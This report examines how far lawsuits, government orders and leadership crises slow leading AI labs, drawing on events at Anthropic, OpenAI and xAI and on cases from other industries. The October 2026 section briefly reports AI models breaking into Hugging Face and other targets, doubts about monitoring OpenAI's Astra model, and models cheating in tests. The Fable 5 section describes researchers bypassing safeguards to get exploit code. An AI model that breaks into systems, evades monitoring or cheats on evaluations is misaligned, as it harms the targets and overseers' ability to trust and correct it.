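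| 2026 | The Pentagon case | Anthropic's business |
|---|---|---|
| March | Notice on the 4th, injunction against the wider ban on the 26th | First-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion |
| April | D.C. Circuit leaves the second designation in force | Announces Claude Mythos |
| May | D.C. Circuit hears arguments | Raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion |
| June | Two thirds of the Pentagon's AI work has moved | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5; second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion |
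| August | Lin rules one designation unlawful | |
| September | D.C. Circuit upholds the other | Releases Fable 5.1; third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion |
| October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | |
| November | No decision on the request | Releases Fable 5.2 and sells about $81 billion of shares |

Investors' behavior is good evidence that the label did not cripple Anthropic. They knew about the dispute and still put in $65 billion while the main question was before the judges. Anthropic later warned in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026), but its shares still sold above the announced price range.

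These figures can't show how much the label cost Anthropic, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without it. Suppose the label cost it $3 billion in sales between January and September. Without the label, its revenue for those nine months would have been $36 billion instead of $33 billion, and its growth would have looked very fast in either case.

The label could also have cost Anthropic almost nothing, or even helped it. Chips were so scarce that spring that Anthropic may have had other customers waiting for any capacity the military gave up. The quarrel also made Claude famous, and at the end of February it became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Some of the new users may have kept using it and become paying customers. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not isolate the label's effect, because the two companies released different models at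 different times, and customers' opinions of those models probably affected sales far more than the Pentagon's actions did.

Lin's injunction blocked the wider ban less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, so the company's results in the following months reflect a narrow exclusion from military work. They are poor evidence of how a full government boycott would have affected it.

### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

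The government's second action directly restricted Anthropic's products. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations that use it to defend their computer systems. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either of them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed on sale.

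Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify several security holes in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration felt that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so the result is fairly easy to check.

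The Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help write standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

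The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Customers therefore got back a slightly less useful product.

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready and might have filled the gap, but the administration asked it to limit that release too. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that customers would first need government clearance, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The general launch followed on 9 July. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes a memo in which Altman told employees that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model" for releases. A White House official later denied that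 OpenAI had needed permission. OpenAI may not have needed it legally, but it had just seen its main competitor lose two products in one evening and had good reason to treat the request as an order.

For about five days, from 26 June until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the general public could not use either company's newest model. The companies' positions had changed little by the end of the episode. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that Anthropic had restored the status quo from before the order.

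Unlike the Pentagon label, the order affected work inside Anthropic. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the Commerce Department did not allow them to use Mythos 5 again for two weeks. If half of the company's researchers were foreign nationals and each worked a fifth more slowly without the new models, Anthropic would have lost a tenth of its research output for two weeks, or about a day and a half of work. That is a tiny loss, but the same order would do more damage to a lab whose models carried out most of its research.

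Anthropic's promises to the government will last longer than the suspension. It now gives officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and it has set aside staff and compute for their tests. If those tests delayed every public release by two weeks, Anthropic's own research would not necessarily slow down. The tests will continue to use some of its compute, though Anthropic has not published how much it has promised. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also kept the right to bring back restrictions if circumstances changed.

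### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy had tried something similar three years earlier. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order that OpenAI stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages, and cited a recent leak of users' data. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

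The regulator published its conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28, four weeks after the block. OpenAI had added a fuller explanation of how it used personal data in training and a form for Europeans to object. New Italian users had to confirm they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain a model, and it kept developing new ones throughout.

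In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of the ChatGPT block by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get round internet blocks rose, as did use of one of them, the Tor network. By the middle of the first week, many people had evidently found a way back to ChatGPT or another way to work.

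The same economists later enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users and found mixed effects, published as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The large fall in the first study is therefore not a reliable measure of ChatGPT's value to a programmer. Both studies also concern the chatbot of early 2023, which could answer questions about code but could not carry out a long task alone. Programmers who hand whole projects to an AI agent would probably be affected more by losing it, though they could now switch to a competitor's.

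### Losing customers and losing the means to train

The Pentagon's label and Italy's block took customers away from a lab, while the June order took away products and briefly cut off some employees' access to them. Italy's regulator also ordered a block on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months that spring. DeepSeek still published improved models in March and May. It gave its models away and earned little from the chatbot, so losing users in two countries hardly affected its research budget.

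To slow a lab's research, a government would have to limit its compute, its staff or the training itself. The United States tried limiting compute in January 2025, when it put the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. Zhipu kept developing models, and by October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks. But this is a weak test of what such a measure would do to OpenAI or Anthropic. All Chinese labs already had trouble buying the best American chips, so the listing hurt Zhipu less than it would hurt a lab that depended on them, and Zhipu could turn to Chinese suppliers. No one can tell how good Zhipu's models would have been without the listing, either.

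No government is publicly known to have ordered a leading lab to stop training. Hegseth's first announcement about Anthropic, on 27 February, probably came closest. It was much broader than the letter that followed, and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the American military could do any business with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with compute. If the Pentagon had enforced the announcement, each would have had to choose between the two customers, and Anthropic could have lost most of the chips it trains on within weeks. But the chips would still have been running in the same data centres, and Google and OpenAI would have been the obvious companies to use them.

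## What happens when a company's leadership breaks down?

A lab can lose researchers when its leaders quarrel, whereas from lawsuits and government orders it mostly loses money, products or customers. OpenAI came close to losing almost its entire staff after such a quarrel in November 2023.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as a director. Brockman quit within hours, and so did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to court documents that GeekWire examined.

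The board put the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in charge, and by Sunday had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only Adam D'Angelo from the old one.

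The people involved gave their accounts under oath much later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said there had been "no one single cause". Newsday reported that the board objected to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to its oversight. For example, Toner and another director had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman testified in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

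Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. In an October 2025 deposition, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her accounts with several of the other people involved, which weakens the memo as evidence. Murati told the court that Altman was "creating chaos" but that she had wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not expected the staff to feel strongly about it.

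### Why the threat to leave worked

OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that they could register on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the OpenAI shares they would give up. That was about $32 million per employee, and nearly twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the offer at up to $29 billion.

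The researchers could have used the same kind of computers at Microsoft, because OpenAI already trained its models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). Moving the team might have delayed its work by only weeks or a few months, though this is uncertain because nobody moved. Signing a letter is also much easier than changing jobs, and some signatories may have been thinking of a planned share sale at an $86 billion valuation, which the crisis had put in doubt.

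Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and "changed the calculus" for the board (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission of benefiting humanity. A director could defend that view if closing OpenAI would stop work she considered dangerous, but much less easily if the same people would continue the work at Microsoft, where the board would have no say.

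Sutskever disagreed with her even at the time. He signed the staff letter and voted to bring Altman back because, he said at the trial, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*). He had a large financial interest in OpenAI's survival, though he said he had not been worried about his shares that weekend.

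Nadella feared a different outcome, in which "all these people leave and they go to our competition". Google DeepMind was receiving more job applications, the software company Salesforce offered to match OpenAI's salaries, and more than a hundred of OpenAI's customers contacted Anthropic. If the staff had scattered among these companies, it would probably have delayed AI development more than if they had moved together, because each group would have had to rebuild the code and data it left behind.

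The same collapse would have mattered more in 2023 than in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic did not sell a comparable model until Claude 3 Opus, a year later. By late 2026 the leading lab was only about two months ahead, so the others could make up for its loss much sooner.

### OpenAI before and after the crisis

OpenAI's next twelve months look much like the twelve before.

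| | November 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main models and products | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Sora (preview of a video model), GPT-4o, o1-preview |
| Largest investment | $10 billion from Microsoft | $6.6 billion from a group of investors |
| Valuation at the end | $86 billion in the planned share sale | $157 billion |

The clearest delay was to the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, which OpenAI postponed from November 2023 to January 2024. The share sale went ahead. OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, or a little more than threefold a year, according to Gizmodo's *Document disclosures reveal Microsoft's influence as OpenAI became a revenue-crazed behemoth*.

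OpenAI released o1-preview, a major research advance, ten months after the crisis. The model worked through a problem at length before answering, and every leading lab soon sold models that did the same. OpenAI did take until August 2025 to release GPT-5, 29 months after GPT-4, and Anthropic and Google caught up in the meantime. But rivals with more money and chips would have narrowed the gap even if Altman had never been dismissed. The comparison rules out a long paralysis at OpenAI, but it doesn't rule out a delay of a month or two.

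Some of the damage came later. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati in September, and both founded competitors.

### Departures that created rivals

The most successful breakaway from OpenAI happened before any of this. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3, and they founded Anthropic in January 2021. Part of the quarrel was about who should be in charge. Sutskever, in his memo, faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman fired.

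OpenAI may have lost time as a result. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. The longer gap is the best evidence that a departure slowed a leading lab, but it is weak evidence because GPT-4 was a much larger project and OpenAI also produced a programming model and ChatGPT in the meantime.

Anthropic took 26 months to start selling its first Claude model and a little over three years to match the best OpenAI model available. It overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in 2026, more than five years after its founding. The split eventually gave the field a second strong lab, but any work OpenAI lost in 2021 took a long time to replace.

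Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the most respected scientists in AI, said he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Pachocki succeeded him, and four months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which drew on research that Sutskever had helped begin. A lab can keep using the ideas of people who have left for some time, so a release soon after a departure is weak evidence that the departure did no harm. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It said at its founding that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so its progress can't be judged by sales.

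Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, raised $2 billion in 2025. That October, 13 months after she left OpenAI, it released Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing open-weight models. Several research leaders left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, but two of them, the company's co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. No model from Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab was among the leaders on the public capability indices at the end of 2026.

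Most of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk left between August 2025 and March 2026, and they went on to separate projects. Igor Babuschkin started an investment firm, and Christian Szegedy, who had left earlier, founded a company that builds AI for checking mathematical proofs. xAI's Grok 4 had topped several benchmarks in July 2025, two years after the company's launch, but by the spring of 2026 Grok was about five months behind OpenAI's best model.

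The departures could have caused that decline, or researchers could have left because the company was already doing badly. Musk's management might explain both. Whatever the cause, frontier AI kept advancing while xAI declined.

### Can a breakaway lab still catch up?

Anthropic's founding by former OpenAI employees suggests that a split adds competitors. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also makes them race faster. But this holds only if each firm can still afford to train a frontier model, which has become far more expensive.

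Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argued in November 2025 that star founders would struggle against companies that have enormous computing capacity and can absorb years of losses. Training one frontier-sized model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a lab also has to pay for the experiments behind that model and then for the next one. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, which would cover a little over two days of its spending on research computing in early 2026. At that rate, the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised would last about eight weeks.

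Sutskever made the same point about money at the trial. Asked whether AI could become powerful without a lot of capital, he answered, "It's the difference between an ant and a cat." His company is betting that a new method can partly make up for a smaller budget. That is possible because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, but an established lab that learned of the method could try it with far more chips.

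Many founders avoid competing with the frontier labs. Periodic Labs, led by the former OpenAI researcher William Fedus, applies AI to science, and Worktrace AI, led by a former OpenAI product manager, automates office work. Murati and two senior OpenAI executives invested in Worktrace, which suggests they did not see it as a threat. Such companies take talent from the frontier labs without adding another competitor to the race.

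A split can still create a strong rival if someone very rich pays for it. Musk's money and data centre brought xAI to the frontier in two years, and Microsoft could have given OpenAI's former staff everything they needed in 2023. A crisis can also reduce the number of labs. During the weekend after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

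Researchers who leave an AI lab today help its competitors soonest by joining one of them rather than starting a new company. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems together with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within two weeks. He could immediately use Anthropic's chips and work with its researchers.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Leike resigned the same week OpenAI released GPT-4o, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then dissolved his team but kept releasing products. A similar dispute broke out in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

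Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-ins by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and other targets. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October, and the three published a four-page letter a week later (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

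OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust".

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

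- Korbak said the company told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies.

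They also denied leaking concerns to the press about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts, because only OpenAI has the evidence it says it relied on. Employers often keep such evidence private for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence does not show that the accusations are false. The three have reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to deny the accusations.

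The dismissals could affect safety work even if they were justified. The letter warned that colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and that OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. A researcher who has seen a colleague escorted out after talking to an auditor may share less with the next auditor, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

Research on more capable models shows no sign of having slowed. The three made up less than 0.1% of OpenAI's employees, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after the news broke. That model cheated less than any other in Gray Swan's tests, but OpenAI had probably done much of the work on it before October. Those tests also can't measure whether employees still report problems.

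Losing safety staff could speed a lab up or slow it down. With fewer people raising objections, it might release models sooner. But if the people who build its safeguards left, a pause like OpenAI's in August could last longer, provided the lab kept to its own rules.

### Which crises could slow a lab, and for how long

Cotra's assumptions about AI research allow a rough estimate of how much departures would slow a lab. They imply that if a lab keeps all its chips, its research speed is proportional to the square root of its labour. The table shows how far the lab would fall behind if it took six months to replace the people it lost.

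| Research labour lost | Fall in research speed | Delay after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3 percent | 5 days |
| 20 percent | 11 percent | 19 days |
| 50 percent | 29 percent | 53 days |
| 97 percent, the share of OpenAI's staff who signed the letter | 83 percent | 151 days |

The last row is the least reliable, since 25 people could hardly keep a modern lab running. The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, so it can't show what a lab loses when its chief scientist leaves. Economists have studied a similar question in scientific fields after a leading figure's death. On the other hand, the formula leaves out progress that comes from training with more compute, and that progress would continue.

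A dismissal that the board reverses within a week should delay a lab by days, or by a few weeks if people remain distracted. When founders leave one at a time, the delay is probably weeks to a few months, and longer if the departures keep coming, as at xAI. A court order removing executives, which Musk sought against Altman and Brockman, would cause a similar delay unless the staff left too.

A lab could lose a year or more if most of its researchers left and investors stopped paying for chips. In November 2023 several investors considered writing down their stakes in OpenAI to zero. Such a loss of confidence would still endanger OpenAI more than Google, which doesn't depend on outside money. Progress at the frontier of AI would be delayed less than the lab's own work.

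Staff who quit in 2026 would also give up more than they would have in 2023, because researchers now rely on their lab's unreleased models. A team that left Anthropic for a new start-up would have to work with whatever models it could buy, while colleagues who stayed would still have the best ones. A mass resignation is therefore a weaker threat than it was against OpenAI's board, unless the new employer has comparable models.

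## Have other industries slowed when a leading firm was stopped?

No leading AI lab has closed, and ROSS Intelligence was too small for its closure to affect frontier AI development. Other fields have lost leaders, and economists have measured what happened next in a few of them. The best of these studies compare the affected companies or scientists with similar ones that had no such loss. This comparison is needed because a field can keep growing after it loses a leader and still end up behind where it would have been.

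### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxi companies are probably the closest comparison with AI labs, because they also depend on machine learning and spend billions before they earn much. In the summer of 2023, Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Alphabet, led the American market. That August, California allowed both to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. The agency said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless rides nationwide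 two days later and recalled all 950 of its cars.

Waymo kept its permits. Five months before Cruise's suspension, Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week and had forecast 100,000 a week by the summer of 2024, which it reached that August. Waymo made the forecast while Cruise was still a strong competitor, so Cruise's collapse does not seem to have slowed or sped up Waymo's growth much.

Waymo has kept expanding since. Fortune reported that it gave 250,000 rides a week by April 2025 and more than half a million by November 2026. The California State Assembly recorded that it was making over a million passenger trips a month in California alone by September 2025. It served the public mainly in Phoenix and San Francisco in October 2023 and now runs in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

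The best driverless technology kept improving after Cruise's suspension, but people in some cities waited two years or more to use it. Cruise had opened to the public in Houston less than two weeks before it was suspended, and Waymo did not open there until 2026. New competitors were also slow to appear, with Tesla and Amazon's Zoox carrying the public only from 2025. Tesla's first cars had an employee on board.

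The suspension was only one cause of Cruise's end. General Motors kept funding the programme for another 14 months, until December 2024, and spent more than $10 billion on it in total. It blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Cruise had almost no revenue, so it could survive only as long as General Motors was willing to fund it. General Motors then moved many of the remaining engineers to its driver-assistance systems, so they no longer worked on robotaxis. The argument that someone else will do the work was right in this case mainly because Waymo already had its own cars, software and staff.

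Waymo has since had trouble too. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The company recalled nearly 4,000 cars, then returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred it from all California freeways after three more cars entered a construction closure and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026)). Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. The ban lasts until the company shows it has fixed the problem, but its cars still run on ordinary streets.

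California has dealt with both companies individually and has also changed the rules for the whole industry. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter safety conditions for permits, more data reporting, and emergency zones that driverless vehicles must leave. The regulations added to the industry's costs but also widened its market by allowing driverless trucks.

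### When a rival's drug fails

When a company suffers a setback, its rivals benefit from having one fewer competitor, but they may also learn that the idea they share with it doesn't work. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) measured which of these effects matters more in drug development.

The study follows 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug against one disease. All were in phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger counted two projects as using the same technology if their drugs acted on the same biological target in the same way. He then compared how often firms abandoned their own projects in the six months after a rival gave up with how often they did so at other times, adjusting for the disease and the project's age.

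| What the failed rival had in common with the firm's project | Change in the rate of abandonment |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same technology | Up 109 percent |
| Same technology, different disease | Up 17 percent |
| Same disease, different technology | No significant change |

Firms therefore gave much more weight to evidence about their technology than to the loss of a competitor. In 2018, for example, a cancer drug from Incyte failed in a late-stage trial. Bristol-Myers Squibb then dropped its own late-stage trials of a drug that worked the same way, which it had bought for $800 million.

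Two firms testing the same idea might each discover independently that it was bad. Krieger checked for this by repeating the analysis on projects too new to have finished their own trials, and the results hardly changed. He also found that firms did not abandon projects more often in the period before the rival's announcement.

The average abandonment rate was only 1.2 percent a quarter, so an increase of 109 percent raises it to about 2.5 percent. At that rate, roughly 95 of every 100 firms would still have the project on their books six months after the most discouraging kind of news. Some of those projects were dormant, however. If a project with no further activity counts as abandoned, the average rate is 4 percent a quarter, and a similar doubling would end about 16 in 100 projects within six months.

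Competition did matter for diseases with fewer drugs in development than the median. There, a firm became less likely to give up on its drug after a rival with a different technology failed, presumably because it could now hope for most of the market. Firms in phase III, the last stage of trials, did not react noticeably to phase II failures. They already had better evidence about their own drugs.

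Abandoning a project does not necessarily slow the search for treatments. Krieger estimates that if firms had ignored one another's failures, they would have spent more than $2 billion keeping their projects running for a total of 1,683 more quarters. Firms could spend that money on more promising projects, though they might also have dropped a few drugs that would have worked.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

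Harm at one institution can lead regulators to doubt a whole field. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. Researchers gave him a modified adenovirus, a common type of virus, to carry a working gene into his liver. His immune system reacted severely, and he died four days later.

The university was partly at fault. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, found that the team had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was too high under the trial's rules. The team had also failed to report earlier side effects properly. In January 2000, the FDA halted all of the university's gene therapy trials.

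But other institutions used adenoviruses too, and their record-keeping was no better. When the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, asked for reports of serious problems in adenovirus trials, it received 691, of which researchers had previously reported only 39. In March 2000 the two agencies announced closer monitoring of gene therapy trials in general, so researchers who had never worked with the Pennsylvania team had to meet new requirements.

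The legal penalty was small by comparison. The university paid the government about $517,000 in a 2005 settlement, and James Wilson, who had led the research, accepted limits on his work with human subjects until 2010. The evidence about the treatment, and the regulators' response to it, held others back.

Gelsinger's death alone does not explain the slow progress of gene therapy, though people often blame it for a lost decade. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Investors lost interest in biotechnology when share prices collapsed after 2000. Then several children in a French trial developed leukaemia after treatment with a different kind of virus, and in early 2003 the FDA paused nearly 30 more trials. The treatments of 1999 may also have been far from ready.

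Scientists worldwide still began roughly a hundred gene therapy trials a year throughout this period, and China approved an adenovirus treatment for cancer in 2003. Many researchers switched to adeno-associated viruses, which provoke a milder immune reaction. Wilson's laboratory discovered several useful ones, and the treatment approved in 2017 used a virus of this type. The field lost time, but it also moved to a safer technology, and nobody knows how soon it would have done so if Gelsinger had lived.

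### The patents AT&T had to share

A court case against a leading company can speed up other companies' work. In 1949 the American government sued AT&T to separate its telephone equipment factories from the rest of the company. AT&T's Bell System ran most of the country's telephones and made more than 90 percent of its own telephone equipment, and AT&T also owned Bell Labs, where scientists had just invented the transistor. The Defense Department lobbied hard for AT&T because it relied on Bell Labs for military research, and in January 1956 the case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept its factories, but it had to stay out of other industries and license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge, with exceptions for a few large companies that already had agreements.

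*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used patent citations to measure what other inventors did with this technology. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if they are free to use. The paper compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate until 1954. They began citing Bell's more often in 1955, when people following the case could already expect a settlement.

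Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than they would have without the decree. Most of the increase came from young and small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 percent, against 6 percent for everyone else. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had licences and got nothing from the decree, did not cite Bell's patents more often. This is good evidence that free licensing caused the rise, since a general surge of interest in Bell's fields should have affected those companies too.

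The increase occurred only outside telecommunications, and the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), confirms this. AT&T's telephone companies kept buying equipment from AT&T's own factories, so a new manufacturer could use the patents but had almost no customers. In electronics, where AT&T did not compete, newcomers could find customers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, called the lawsuit "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry".

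AT&T also kept investing in research. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, though it concentrated more on telephones, the only business AT&T was still allowed to pursue. AT&T built on its own old patents slightly less than before, but the decline was only about a third as large as the increase among other companies. Regulators set its prices to give it a fair return on its investments, so it had little reason to cut research. An AI lab that a court forced to share its technology would have no such guarantee, and might cut its research if rivals could copy the results immediately.

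### When a star scientist dies

Deaths show the effect of losing a leading researcher more clearly than resignations do, because scientists often resign when their work or their employer is already in trouble. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They identified 3,076 small research areas where these scientists had worked and matched those areas with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist had survived.

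After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the area than expected from the comparison, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 percent more. Co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers before the death, so the two changes are closer in number of papers than the percentages suggest. Total output rose by about 5 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. By the fifth year, the outsiders' gain had fully made up for the co-authors' decline.

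That slightly overstates the recovery, because the counts exclude papers by the scientist who died. But the newcomers' work drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate share of it became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. They were also less likely to enter a field where the star's old collaborators still controlled access to funding or publication.

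These findings would apply only partly to someone like Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI but continued working in the field. The study does suggest that a lab's remaining researchers could suffer for years after such a departure without any lasting fall in the field's output.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The Cruise and gene therapy cases turned out differently partly because rivals shared the fault only in gene therapy. California objected to Cruise's software and its lack of candour, so Waymo had little to change. Many gene therapy trials used adenoviruses and had poor reporting, so regulators acted against more than one institution. Two cases could fit that explanation by chance, but Krieger found the same pattern in thousands of decisions by drug companies. The Bell patents and the dead scientists need a different explanation, since nobody thought their ideas were faulty. In those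 cases, other people did more because a powerful incumbent had become less of an obstacle.

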